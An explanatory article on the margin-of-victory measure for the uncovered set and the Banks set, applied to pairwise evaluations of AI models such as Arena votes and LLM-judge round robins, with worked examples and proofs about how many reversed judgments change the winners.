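# Margin of victory for the uncovered set and the Banks set: how many reversed judgments change which AI models win a pairwise evaluation

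## Pairwise judgments, tournaments and winner sets

The margin of victory is a measure from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision. It applies to any contest in which competitors meet two at a time. A winner's margin is the smallest number of head-to-head results that would have to be reversed for it to stop being a winner. A loser's margin is the smallest number that would have to be reversed to make it a winner, written with a minus sign. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2019) defined the measure in *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory*, with sports leagues and elections in mind. Comparisons of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, often take the same form. A person or another model picks the better of two answers, and somebody then has to work out from thousands of such picks which models won.

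### Where the judgments come from

One of the best-known collections belongs to Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and that later became a company called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers from models whose names stay hidden until after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that people vote on pairs because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading scale, but each of them can say which of two answers they prefer. Each such verdict is a judgment, or vote.

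According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official rankings count only votes that people cast while both models were anonymous. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records further filters. Since July 2025 Arena has thinned out very common prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and has dropped conversations in which the user tries to get a model to reveal its name, which make up less than 4% of the total. Since September 2025 it has also removed users with statistically odd voting patterns. In May 2026 Arena began to include votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. Those votes leaned towards the answer on the left, and Arena corrects for this when it computes scores.

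Human votes are slow to gather, so many evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that decides which answer is better. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the example of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with GPT-4 as a judge, and presents the method as a cheap approximation to human preference. An LLM judge makes it practical to run a full round robin, in which the judge compares the answers of every pair of models on every prompt in a fixed list. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so 500 prompts require 95,000 judgments. Every pair then has the same number of judgments, unlike in an arena, where the platform decides which models are compared and how often.

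### From judgments to a ranking

Arena ranks its models by Bradley–Terry scores. Each model x gets a single number s(x), and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one model beats the other:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that the stronger model wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting the scores means finding the set that makes the observed votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of how often the platform shows that pair, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate the fit. Arena then rescales the scores to the range used for chess ratings, which does not change the predictions.

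In January 2024 the collection held about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. Arena (2026) put its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 at 9,241,799 votes and 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520. By the usual chess formula, a seven-point lead means that the leader should win about 51 of 100 decisive votes against the runner-up. Because gaps are this small, Arena prints a raw rank and a rank spread beside each score. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow, so the best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own.

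All of this assumes that one number per model is enough, which isn't always true. Suppose three models have 100 votes on each pair, and A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 55 to 45. These results form a cycle, but Bradley–Terry scores still rank the models. When every pair has the same number of votes, the scores rank models by total votes won, which is 105 for A, 100 for B and 95 for C. So A tops the leaderboard, and the fitted scores predict that A wins 53 of 100 votes against C, although it won only 45.

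Ten times as many votes in the same proportions would only narrow the confidence intervals around the same wrong prediction. Chiang and colleagues point out that their intervals remain statistically valid even where the Bradley–Terry formula does not describe the true win rates. But the intervals are then for the best-fitting scores, which can still rank a particular pair in the wrong order.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, made the same complaint about the chess rating system Elo, which uses the same kind of formula. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and predicts even odds in every match, although each result is certain. The paper cites work that found such circles among Go programs and in records of human chess. It also gives examples without circles. In one, three agents compete in five events, and one agent beats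 each of the other two in most events, but Elo ties it for first place with one of them. Another shows that ratings of this kind depend partly on which other agents are in the pool. A beats C 90% of the time, but after ten copies of a middling agent B join the pool, the ratings predict only 63%.

### Tournaments and rules for picking winners

The alternative is to keep the head-to-head results and drop the single number. For each pair of models, we draw an arrow from the model that wins the majority of the judgments between them to the other model. We call this arrow the pairwise result. In mathematics, a set of models with exactly one pairwise result for every pair is a tournament, and no model is eliminated for losing. This method loses information, since a 51–49 win and a 95–5 win become the same arrow, but it doesn't assume that the models can be ranked in a single order.

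An LLM-judged round robin yields a tournament almost directly, apart from tied pairs, which need a tie-break. Arena data take more work. With 427 models there are 90,951 pairs, which works out to about 100 votes per pair on average, but the votes are spread unevenly. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows for extra sampling of new and leading models and for the retirement of old ones, and a model that left the site in 2024 has never met one that arrived in 2026. Building a tournament from these data therefore requires either restricting it to models that all met each other or deciding how to handle the missing pairs. Brill and colleagues note that their framework can handle missing results. If the missing arrows are filled in arbitrarily and the known ones are given prohibitively large reversal weights, the margin shows whether a model could still win,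 and whether it must win whatever the missing results turn out to be. LMArena has released its ranking code and samples of its votes.

A tournament solution is a rule that picks a nonempty set of winners from any tournament. The set can have several members because, when three models beat one another in a cycle, no rule can fairly prefer one of them. A small invented example with five models illustrates the usual rules.

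| Model | Beats | Number of wins | In the top cycle | In the uncovered set | In the Banks set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, E | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | D, E | 2 | yes | no | no |
| D | A, E | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| E | nobody | 0 | no | no | no |

A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other model head to head. There is none here, but A would be one if it had beaten D.

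A model's Copeland score is its number of wins, and the Copeland set contains the models with the highest score, in this case A and B.

The top cycle is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Equivalently, it contains the models that can reach every other model through a chain of wins of any length. In the example, it contains every model except E, because A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

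One model covers another if it beats every model that the other beats. It must then also beat the other model, since if it lost to that model, it would have to beat itself. B covers C because C beats only D and E, and B beats both. Covering is a strong reason to prefer one model to another, as the covered model does no better against any opponent.

The uncovered set contains the models that no model covers, here A, B and D. An equivalent description, often easier to use, is that a model is uncovered exactly when it reaches every other model in at most two winning steps. D loses to B but reaches it in two steps, because D beats A and A beats B. C needs three steps to reach B, through D and A. The two descriptions agree because, if x cannot reach y in at most two steps, then y beats x and everything x beats, so y covers x. C and D have two wins each, but only D is in the set, because D's win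 over A gives it a two-step route to B, while C's win over D gives C no such route.

A model belongs to the Banks set if it is at the top of a group that meets two conditions. The group's members can be ranked so that each beats everyone below it, and no model outside the group beats every member. D qualifies through the group D, A, E because D beats A and E, A beats E, and the outsiders B and C both lose to A. C does not qualify because it beats only D and E, and B beats C, D and E, so B beats every member of any group C can head.

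The Banks set always lies inside the uncovered set. If x covers y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so x beats every member of any group that y could head, which keeps y out of the Banks set. The two sets coincide in the example but can differ in larger tournaments. If there is a Condorcet winner, both rules select only that model, because it covers all the others. The Copeland set and the top cycle also contain only the Condorcet winner in that case.

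### The margin of victory

These rules tend to select many winners. Brill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that in a large random tournament the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set almost never exclude anyone. Because such a long list of winners is not much use, they use the margin of victory to distinguish between them.

The margin of victory is defined using reversal sets. A reversal set is a set of pairwise results whose joint reversal changes one model's status. It is destructive if the reversal removes a winner from the winner set, and constructive if it brings a loser in. A winner's margin of victory is the size of its smallest destructive reversal set, and a loser's is minus the size of its smallest constructive one. Winners therefore have margins of 1 or more, and losers have margins of −1 or less.

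A winner can drop out of the winner set because the result between two of its rivals is reversed, even if none of its own results change. A winner's margin is the smallest number of reversals, anywhere in the tournament, that can remove it. A winner with margin 3 therefore stays in the set after any one or two reversals, whether they happen by chance or are chosen to remove it.

Suppose model x beats y and z, and y beats z. Only x wins under either rule, and its margin is 1, because reversing its result against y leaves y beating everybody. Both losers have margin −1, since y would also win after that reversal, and if z beat x, the three models would form a cycle and all of them would win. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020), a second paper by the same three researchers, uses the original order to show that y and z can have equal margins although y covers z. The researchers prove a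 weaker result for both the uncovered set and the Banks set, that a covering model's margin is never lower than that of the model it covers. They also observe that one reversal changes a model's margin by at most 1, except when the model switches between winning and losing, which changes the margin by 2 because it cannot be zero.

The definition also has a weighted form. Each arrow has a weight, and the margin is the smallest total weight of a reversal set instead of the smallest number of arrows. If an arrow's weight is the number of judgments needed to reverse it, this margin is called the vote-weighted margin.

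Election researchers had long used "margin of victory" for the number of ballots that would have to change before an election came out differently. That is one number for the whole election, whereas Brill and colleagues gave each alternative its own. The idea also draws on the theory of bribery in voting, which supplied the terms "constructive" and "destructive" and the question of how much bribery it takes to make a candidate win or lose. One version, which Faliszewski and colleagues studied in 2009 as "microbribery", lets the briber change a voter's verdict on a single pair of candidates, even if the voter's preferences then no longer form a ranking. This assumption is rather artificial for ordinary elections, but it fits an arena closely, because visitors judge one pair at a time and never submit a ranking.

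The first paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2020 and covered how hard the margin is to compute and how large it can get. The second appeared at the 2021 conference and contained the structural results and experiments on random tournaments. *Margin of Victory for Tournament Solutions* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2022) is a journal article that merges and extends both.

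### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether an evaluation is robust can mean asking whether a particular model would stay a winner, whether the list of winners would stay the same, or how many individual judgments would have to be reversed to change either. These questions can have very different answers.

In a tournament of four models, suppose X beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. X is the Condorcet winner and so the only winner under both rules. If the result between X and B is reversed, X is still a winner because it beats D, which beats B. X also remains a winner after any other single reversal. If the results between X and B and between D and B are both reversed, B beats every other model and X is no longer a winner, so the margin of X is 2.

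The list of winners is more fragile, changing from X alone to X, B and D after the first reversal. A winner set changes whenever any model enters or leaves it, so by definition the minimum number of reversals needed to change it is the smallest absolute margin of any model. Here that number is 1, because each loser has margin −1. A high margin for the leading model therefore does not ensure that the rest of the list is stable.

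Suppose X beats B by 52 votes to 48 and every other arrow represents a 70–30 result. If three voters switch sides, B beats X by 51 to 49, and the list of winners changes. Removing X from the list also requires reversing one of the 70–30 results, which takes 21 more switched votes, for a total of 24. Deleting votes instead of switching them takes more votes, because each deletion closes the gap by one rather than two. Changing the list then takes five deletions, and removing X takes 46.

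## The uncovered set: six models worked by hand

The four-model example was small enough to settle by trying reversals one at a time. Six models have 15 pairwise results, so there are 32,767 sets of results we could reverse. For the uncovered set, we don't have to try them all, because a winner's margin equals a count of short chains of wins.

Brill and colleagues illustrate their definition with a tournament of six alternatives. We can treat the alternatives as AI models, A to F, and each arrow as the majority verdict on a pair.

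| Model | Beats | Loses to | Number of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nobody | B, C, D, E, F | 0 |
| B | A, E | C, D, F | 2 |
| C | A, B, F | D, E | 3 |
| D | A, B, C | E, F | 3 |
| E | A, C, D | B, F | 3 |
| F | A, B, D, E | C | 4 |

The model with the later letter wins every pair, except that B beats E and C beats F. If F had beaten C, F would be the Condorcet winner.

### Finding the winners

A model is in the uncovered set if it reaches every other model in at most two winning steps. C, D, E and F all do, so all four are winners. F beats every model except C, which it reaches through D or E. E beats A, C and D, and reaches B through C or D, and F through C. D beats A, B and C, and reaches E through B, and F through C. C beats A, B and F, and reaches D through F, and E through B or F.

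B is not in the uncovered set. Only C beats F, and B loses to C, so B needs three steps to reach F (through E and C). F covers B because it beats B as well as A and E, the two models that B beats. A is not in the set either, because it beats no other model and so can't reach any.

The Copeland set contains only F, because F has the most wins. The uncovered set also contains C, D and E. C beats F, and D and E reach F only because they beat C. If C's win over F is reversed, F beats every other model and is the only winner left, so C, D and E all have margin 1.

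Other single reversals each remove one of the three. If D beat F, D would beat A, B, C and F, and would cover C. If D beat E, D would cover E. If E beat B, E would beat A, B, C and D, and would cover D, even though D was not in the reversed comparison.

F is harder to remove. If it lost to E, it would still reach E through B, and if it lost to B, it would still reach B through D. But if it lost to both, it would beat only A and D, while E would beat A, C, D and F, so E would cover F. The margin of F is therefore at most 2. We could show that it is exactly 2 by checking all 15 single reversals, but a quicker method works for a tournament of any size.

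### Counting routes

A route from x to y is a chain of one or two wins leading from x to y. A winner x stays in the uncovered set as long as it has a route to every other model. Removing x requires breaking every route from x to at least one other model, and reversing any one win on a route breaks that route.

The direct route, if there is one, is the arrow from x to y. A route through a third model z consists of the arrow from x to z and the arrow from z to y, and no route through a different model uses either of these. The routes from x to y therefore have no arrows in common, so each reversal breaks at most one of them. Five routes need five reversals. The cheapest way to remove x is to choose the y to which it has the fewest routes:

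routes(x, y) = (1 if x beats y, otherwise 0) + (the number of models z such that x beats z and z beats y)

margin of x = the smallest value of routes(x, y) over all other models y

Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, use the same fact about routes to study a version of the uncovered set that takes the size of each win into account. Their algorithm goes through each of x's rivals and, for each rival, every model that could lie on a route to it. When each pair has only one comparison, their rule becomes the ordinary uncovered set and their algorithm computes the sum above. For the vote-weighted margin, the number of votes needed to break a route is the number needed to reverse its easiest arrow.

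Here are the counts for the six models, with each row giving the routes from one model to the others.

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E | to F | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |

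F has two routes to C, for example, one through D and one through E. Since F has at least two routes to every model, no single reversal can make it a loser, and its margin is 2. A model with a zero in its row is a loser. The losers' margins are −2 for A and −1 for B. They aren't in the table because it counts existing routes, and a loser needs new routes to become a winner.

An extra win does not always raise a model's margin. If F had also beaten C, it would be the Condorcet winner, but its margin would still be 2, because it would still have only two routes to D (directly and through E) and two to E (directly and through B). Brill and colleagues prove that turning one of a model's losses into a win never lowers its margin under the uncovered set or the Banks set.

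A model with fewer wins can have the higher margin. Brill and colleagues construct a nine-model tournament in which one model has four wins and margin 1, while another has three wins and margin 2. The model with four wins has only one route to one of its rivals. The model with three wins beats three strong models, which beat one another in a cycle and each beat all five remaining models. It therefore has three routes to each of those five and two routes to each strong model, one direct and one through the strong model that beats it.

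### Why reversing an arrow differs from deleting it

We have not yet checked whether reversing arrows creates a new route from x to y. A reversed arrow stays in the tournament, pointing the other way, so it could form part of such a route. If we deleted arrows instead, breaking all the old routes would be enough to separate the two models.

This can happen even with six models. E's only route to D is its direct win, so if we delete that arrow, E can't reach D in two steps, and deleting D's win over A as well makes no difference. If we reverse both arrows instead, D beats E, but A now beats D and E still beats A. The second reversal undoes the effect of the first because E can reach D through A, so E stays in the uncovered set.

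The smallest reversal sets avoid this problem, and the reason is simple for routes of at most two steps. Breaking the old routes with the fewest reversals means reversing one arrow on each route and nothing else. Every such arrow starts at x or ends at y, so reversing it takes a win from x, gives one to y, or does both. A new route would require x to gain a win or y to gain a loss, and neither happens. So if x has r routes to y, r reversals, one on each route, are enough to remove x.

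Fewer reversals can't be enough, even if they are spread across the whole tournament. If x has dropped out, there is some y it no longer reaches. Every old route from x to that y must contain a reversed arrow, and the routes share no arrows, so there are at least as many reversals as routes. This completes the proof of the formula.

The two-step formula follows directly from a more general result, Lemma 3.2 in the journal article by Brill and colleagues. The lemma covers rules that pick the models able to reach every other model in at most k steps. The uncovered set is the case k = 2, and the top cycle is the case where chains can have any length. A length-bounded cut for x is a set of arrows whose deletion leaves x with no chain of at most k steps to some other model. According to the lemma, the smallest destructive reversal sets for x are exactly its smallest length-bounded cuts.

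With longer chains, reversing an arrow that touches neither x nor y could in principle open a new chain between them. The proof rules this out by splitting chains and rejoining the pieces. Suppose that reversing a smallest cut between x and y opens a new chain of at most k steps that uses one reversed arrow, which originally ran from u to v and now runs from v to u. Some old chain of at most k steps must have contained this arrow and no other arrow of the cut, because otherwise we could leave the arrow out and have a smaller cut.

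The two chains can now be recombined. One new combination follows the start of the new chain from x to v, then the end of the old chain from v to y. The other follows the start of the old chain from x to u, then the end of the new chain from u to y. These combined chains use neither the arrow nor its reversal, so together they have at most 2k − 2 steps, and at least one has fewer than k. Neither contains an arrow of the cut, so that short chain already existed and the cut did not break it, which contradicts the assumption that the cut separated x from y. If the new chain uses several reversed arrows, the same argument works with more pieces.

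The restriction to smallest cuts is necessary. Brill and colleagues give a counterexample for chains of up to three steps, in which reversing the three arrows of a larger-than-necessary cut, instead of deleting them, creates a new three-step chain. Similarly, reversing E's win over D and D's win over A in the example above creates a new two-step chain.

### What the calculation costs

For one winner among n models, the formula requires checking the direct arrow and n − 2 possible intermediate models for each of the n − 1 rivals, which makes (n − 1)² checks, or 25 in the example. Döring and Peters likewise give a running time for one winner that grows with the square of the number of models. Computing the margins of all winners can therefore take time that grows with the cube, so with twice as many models it can take about eight times as long.

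A complete tournament of 427 models, the size of Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, would need about 77 million checks, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The calculation is also easy to program. If M is a table with a 1 wherever the row model beats the column model and a 0 elsewhere, then M + M² contains all the route counts, because M counts the one-step routes and M² counts the two-step routes.

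Counting routes gives the number of reversals only when the routes have at most two steps, because longer routes can share arrows. Lemma 3.2 still reduces the problem to finding a smallest cut, and fast methods exist when routes are limited to three steps or can be any length. For any fixed limit of four or more steps, however, Brill and colleagues prove that computing a winner's margin is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large tournament.

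### Which results keep a winner in

The margin measures how many results must be wrong for a winner to lose its place. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) examines, for several rules, the smallest collection of results that guarantees a winner's place whatever the other results are. For the uncovered set, this collection always contains one result fewer than there are models. The paper suggests using such collections as short, checkable explanations of why a model won.

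Five of the fifteen results are enough to show that F is in the uncovered set. F beats A, B, D and E, and D beats C, so F reaches every other model in at most two steps. A sceptical reader can re-check those five results and ignore the other ten. C also needs only five results, which are its wins over A, B and F, and F's wins over D and E. The number of results needed therefore doesn't distinguish a secure winner from a fragile one.

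F and C differ in how many alternative explanations they have. Suppose the reader finds an error and D in fact beat F. F's place then follows from five other results: its wins over A, B and E, and E's wins over C and D. Because F has margin 2, such a replacement exists whichever single result is wrong. But every sufficient collection for C must include its win over F and F's win over D, since C can't reach F or D without them. If either of those results is wrong, C has no replacement.

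Sufficient collections also help when some pairs of models have not been compared. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026), motivated partly by cycles in language-model evaluations, uses known results to bound the uncovered set. A model with known routes to all others is in the set however the missing comparisons turn out. A model x is out of the set if some model y is known to beat it and, for every other model z, it is known that y beats z or z beats x. In the example, F's wins over A, B, D and E and C's win over B are enough to rule out B. Models that meet neither condition stay undecided until more results arrive.

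### How high a margin can go

No winner among n models can have a margin above n/2, rounded down. Brill and colleagues prove this as follows. The n − 1 models other than the winner x have (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 results among themselves, so they average (n − 2)/2 wins each, and at least one of them, y, has that many or more. Even if y also lost to x, it has at most n/2 losses, rounded down. Reversing those losses makes y the Condorcet winner, so x no longer wins.

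The argument works for any rule that selects only the Condorcet winner when there is one, so it also covers the Banks set, the Copeland set and the top cycle. F's ceiling is 3. D and E each beat three of the models other than F. D loses only to E and F, so reversing both losses makes D the Condorcet winner and removes F. This again shows that F's margin can't exceed 2.

A margin of 3 is possible with six models. This happens when X beats all five others and those five form a ring in which each beats the next two. X then has three routes to each rival, one direct and two through the models that beat that rival. Brill and colleagues use rings of this kind to show that the ceiling can be reached for every number of models, removing one model from the ring when that number is odd.

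So a model reaches the maximum margin only if it beats every rival and those rivals are closely matched among themselves. If one rival beats all the others, the Condorcet winner has margin 1, because reversing its win over that rival gives the rival a perfect record. A leaderboard with two outstanding models can therefore have a less secure winner than one with a single leader and closely matched models behind it.

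The ceiling grows much more slowly than the number of results. It is 3 for six models (15 results), 10 for twenty models (190 results) and 50 for 100 models (4,950 results). In a 100-model tournament, someone who chooses which results to reverse can therefore remove any winner from the winning set by reversing at most 50, about 1% of the total. To compare tournaments of different sizes, Brill and colleagues suggest dividing each margin by its ceiling. F's margin of 2 among six models then becomes two thirds, while the same margin among twenty models becomes one fifth.

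### How easily the list of winners changes

The smallest absolute margin among the six models is 1, so one reversal is enough to change the list of winners.

Eleven of the 15 possible single reversals change the list of winners. Seven remove at least one of C, D and E, and the other four add B. One of those four is a win for A, the weakest model, over F, the strongest. B would then reach F through A, and since B already reaches every other model, it would join the winners. The four reversals that leave the list unchanged are those that would give A a win over B, C, D or E.

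If any one of the 15 results were wrong, it would still be correct to report that F is a winner, but 11 of the 15 possible single errors would make it false to report that the winners are C, D, E and F.

### Telling apart winners with equal margins

C, D and E all have margin 1, but any one of two reversals removes C, any one of four removes D, and any one of three removes E. Brill and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by counting the smallest reversal sets, which here are these single reversals. They can be found in the route table, because a model with margin 1 drops out whenever someone reverses an arrow on its only route to another model.

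- C has only one route to D, through F, and only its direct win over F. C drops out if either its win over F or F's win over D is reversed.
- D has only one route each to C, E and F. The arrows on those routes are D's wins over B and C, B's win over E, and C's win over F.
- E has only one route each to D and F. The arrows are E's wins over C and D, and C's win over F.

By this measure C is the most secure of the three and D the least, although each has three wins. If exactly one of the 15 results were wrong, and each were equally likely to be the wrong one, the probability of dropping out would be 13% for C, 20% for E and 27% for D.

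F has nine smallest reversal sets, but each requires two reversals, so their number doesn't make F more fragile than D. Brill and colleagues also ask how many reversal sets of any size up to some limit remove a given winner. Counting this way puts all four models on the same scale. There are 105 ways to choose two results out of 15, and a count by hand gives the following.

| Model | Margin | Single reversals that remove it (of 15) | Pairs of reversals that remove it (of 105) |
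|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 39 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 31 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Pairs of reversals give the same order as single reversals, with F well ahead, then C, E and D. Two errors can also cancel out. Of the 14 pairs that include the reversal of E's win over D, 11 remove E from the uncovered set. In the other three, the second reversal opens a new route from E to D.

These counts treat every result as equally easy to reverse, but in real evaluations some results are closer than others. If C beat F in a 51–49 vote and F beat D in a 90–10 vote, nearly all of C's risk would come from the first result. Brill and colleagues leave open how hard it is to count smallest reversal sets in general. For six models, the count can be done by hand, and it distinguishes three winners with the same margin of victory.

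## The Banks set: seven models where the two rules disagree

The Banks set originally described the options that one person can get a committee to choose by setting the order of its votes, if all the voters know one another's preferences and think ahead. The committee votes on two options at a time, and the loser of each vote drops out until one option is left. Banks (1985) worked out which options these are in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*.

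Suppose the committee first votes between a bill and an amended version, then votes between the winner and the status quo. If a majority prefers the status quo to the original bill, choosing the original bill in the first vote leads to the status quo. Voters who see this treat the first vote as a choice between the amended bill and the status quo, so the original bill cannot win.

The same reasoning works for an agenda of any length. We go through the agenda backwards from the last option, keeping an option only if it beats every option kept so far. The last one we keep is the decision. The kept options form a cycle-free group: we can rank them so that each beats all those below it. No outsider beats them all, because we would have kept that outsider too. Conversely, if x tops such a group, the agenda-setter can schedule the group's members last, in rank order starting with x. None of the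 options scheduled earlier beats the whole group, so x wins. The political scientist Nicholas Miller conjectured in 1980 that an agenda-setter could obtain exactly the uncovered options, but Banks showed that some uncovered options cannot win under any agenda.

Nobody sets an agenda or votes strategically in a model evaluation. Arena's visitors don't know which models they are judging, and no later vote depends on their choice. An LLM judge in a round robin scores each pair separately. So the fact that strategic voters could end up choosing a model is no reason to call it a winner.

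Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), in *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight*, obtained the same set without strategic voting. Their committee considers the options one after another and adopts a new one only if a majority prefers it to the current choice and to every earlier choice. The Banks set consists of the options this process can end with. Miller and colleagues call the two procedures mirror images because one committee remembers its past choices, the other foresees its future votes, and reversing the order of voting turns one calculation into the other. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton also obtained the Banks set, in a model where the agenda itself results from strategic choices.

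The version with memory does make sense for AI models. A company could decide to replace its chatbot's model only with one that beats the current model and every model it used before. It would then never return to a model it had dropped. If it compared candidates only with the current model, it could switch forever among three models that beat one another in a cycle.

Most evaluators don't run such a process, but they can still use membership of the Banks set as evidence about a model. A Banks winner tops a shortlist whose ranking no result contradicts, and every model off the shortlist loses to at least one model on it. For every rival that beats an uncovered model, the uncovered model beats some third model that beats the rival. Unlike the models on a Banks winner's shortlist, these third models may beat one another in a cycle, in which case they don't fit into one ranking.

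### An uncovered model outside the Banks set

In the following tournament, x beats y1, y2 and y3, which form a cycle, and loses to z1, z2 and z3. Each z loses to the y with the same number and beats the other two. The z's also form a cycle, but the results among them don't affect whether either rule selects x.

| Model | Beats | Number of wins | Margin, uncovered set | Margin, Banks set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
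| x | y1, y2, y3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| y1 | y2, z1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| y2 | y3, z2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| y3 | y1, z3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| z1 | x, y2, y3, z2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| z2 | x, y1, y3, z3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| z3 | x, y1, y2, z1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

x reaches each y directly and each z through the y with the same number, so it is uncovered. It has only one route to each z, so its margin under the uncovered set is 1.

To be in the Banks set, x would have to beat every other member of a cycle-free group, and no model outside the group could beat all its members. x beats only y1, y2 and y3, and the group can include at most two of them because the three form a cycle. If y3 is left out, z3 beats every member of the group. Likewise, z1 does if y1 is left out, and z2 does if y2 is left out, so x is not in the Banks set. A company that started with y2 and switched to y1 and then to x would therefore switch again to z3,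 which beats all three.

Reversing z1's win over y2 is enough to bring x into the Banks set. After that, y2 beats both z1 and z2, and y3 beats z3, so no other model beats all of x, y2 and y3. The margin of x under the Banks set is therefore −1. The same reversal brings in y2, which is the top model in the group y2, z1, z2, y3.

Of the 21 single reversals, 12 bring x into the Banks set. Six of these turn a z's win over a y into a loss, three give x a win over one of the z's, and three break the cycle among the y's, so that x can top a group containing all of them. Six other reversals remove x from the uncovered set by breaking its only route to one of the z's. The remaining three reverse results among the z's and change neither verdict on x. If exactly one result were wrong, and each were equally likely to be wrong, the verdict on x would change with probability 57% under the Banks set and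 29% under the uncovered set.

Banks used a larger example of the same kind, with nine options. An uncovered option is left out of the Banks set because the options it beats include a cycle. Reversing one result in that cycle puts the option in the Banks set but does not change the uncovered set. Banks concluded that the right set of outcomes must respond to such minor differences. This sensitivity is reasonable when the majority preferences are certain, but it is a drawback in a model evaluation, where some results may be errors.

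Seven models are the fewest for which the two rules can disagree. Suppose x is uncovered, so every model that beats x loses to some model that x beats. To be in the Banks set, x must also top a cycle-free group in which every outsider loses to some member. If the models x beats contain no cycle, which is always true when there are at most two of them, x and those models form such a group. If at most two models beat x, we can form the group from x and, for each model that beats x, one model that x beats and that defeats it. That adds at most two models to x, too few to create a cycle. A disagreement therefore needs at least three models that x beats and three that beat x, which makes seven with x included.

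So both rules pick C, D, E and F as the winners in the previous section's six-model tournament. Because reversing results doesn't change the number of models, all the margins are also the same under both rules. For up to six models, counting routes gives every winner's Banks margin.

### Finding a winner and recognising one

Finding one Banks winner is easy. We pick any model, look for one that beats it, then for one that beats both, and continue until no model beats all those collected. The last model we added is a Banks winner. *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"* (Hudry, 2004) showed that the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of pairs of models. With 427 models, we would look up at most 90,951 results, one for each pair.

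The winner we find depends on where we start and the order in which we look. Woeginger (2003), in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize*, proved that deciding whether the search could end at a particular model is NP-complete. Given the right group, we can quickly check a "yes" answer, but no known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every large tournament.

An evaluator can show that a model is in the Banks set by publishing its group and letting readers check the results. Naming a model that covers it is enough to show that a model is outside the uncovered set. But no model covers x in the example above, so to show that x is outside the Banks set, the evaluator has to account for every group that x could top. With three y's this takes a few lines, but no known method keeps such explanations short in general.

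Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, mention comparisons of language-model responses as one source of tournaments. They prove that recognising the winners under another selective rule, the tournament equilibrium set, is PSPACE-complete. Researchers generally believe PSPACE-complete problems are even harder than NP-complete ones.

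### Why the margin stays hard for a known winner

Finding a model's margin remains difficult even when we already know that the model is a Banks winner. Brill and colleagues prove this by showing how to turn any question about Banks membership into a question about the margin of a model that is certainly a winner.

Adding two new models, p and q, to any tournament can ensure that a given model x in it is a Banks winner. Model x beats both new models. Model p beats q and every old model that beats x, and q beats every old model that x beats. The new models lose all their other comparisons. Model x is then a Banks winner because of the group x, p, since every model that beats x loses to p.

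The margin of x now depends on the original tournament:

- If x was not in the original Banks set, reversing its win over p removes it. Any group that x tops after that contains only old models and perhaps q. Some old model beats all the old members, including x, and every old model that beats x also beats q. That model therefore beats the whole group, and the margin of x is 1.
- If x was in the original Banks set, no single reversal removes it. It already topped a group of old models, which still works unless someone reverses a result between two old models or the win of x over q. If x loses to q, the group x, p still works, because p beats q. If a result between two old models changes, the group x, p, q works. The models that already beat x lose to p, and a model that beats x only because of the reversal loses to q. The margin is therefore at least 2.

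Any fast method for telling a margin of 1 from a larger one would therefore also decide Banks membership quickly. So computing the margin is NP-hard, even when every reversal counts the same. Vote-weighted margins are at least as hard to compute, because equal weights are a special case.

Applying the construction to the seven models above gives a nine-model tournament in which x is a Banks winner with margin 1, because x was outside the original Banks set. Its margin under the uncovered set is 2, because it now has a second route to each z, through p, and at least two routes to every other model. If y2 had beaten z1 in the original tournament, the Banks margin of x would be at least 2. To find the Banks margin, we therefore also have to determine whether x is in the original Banks set.

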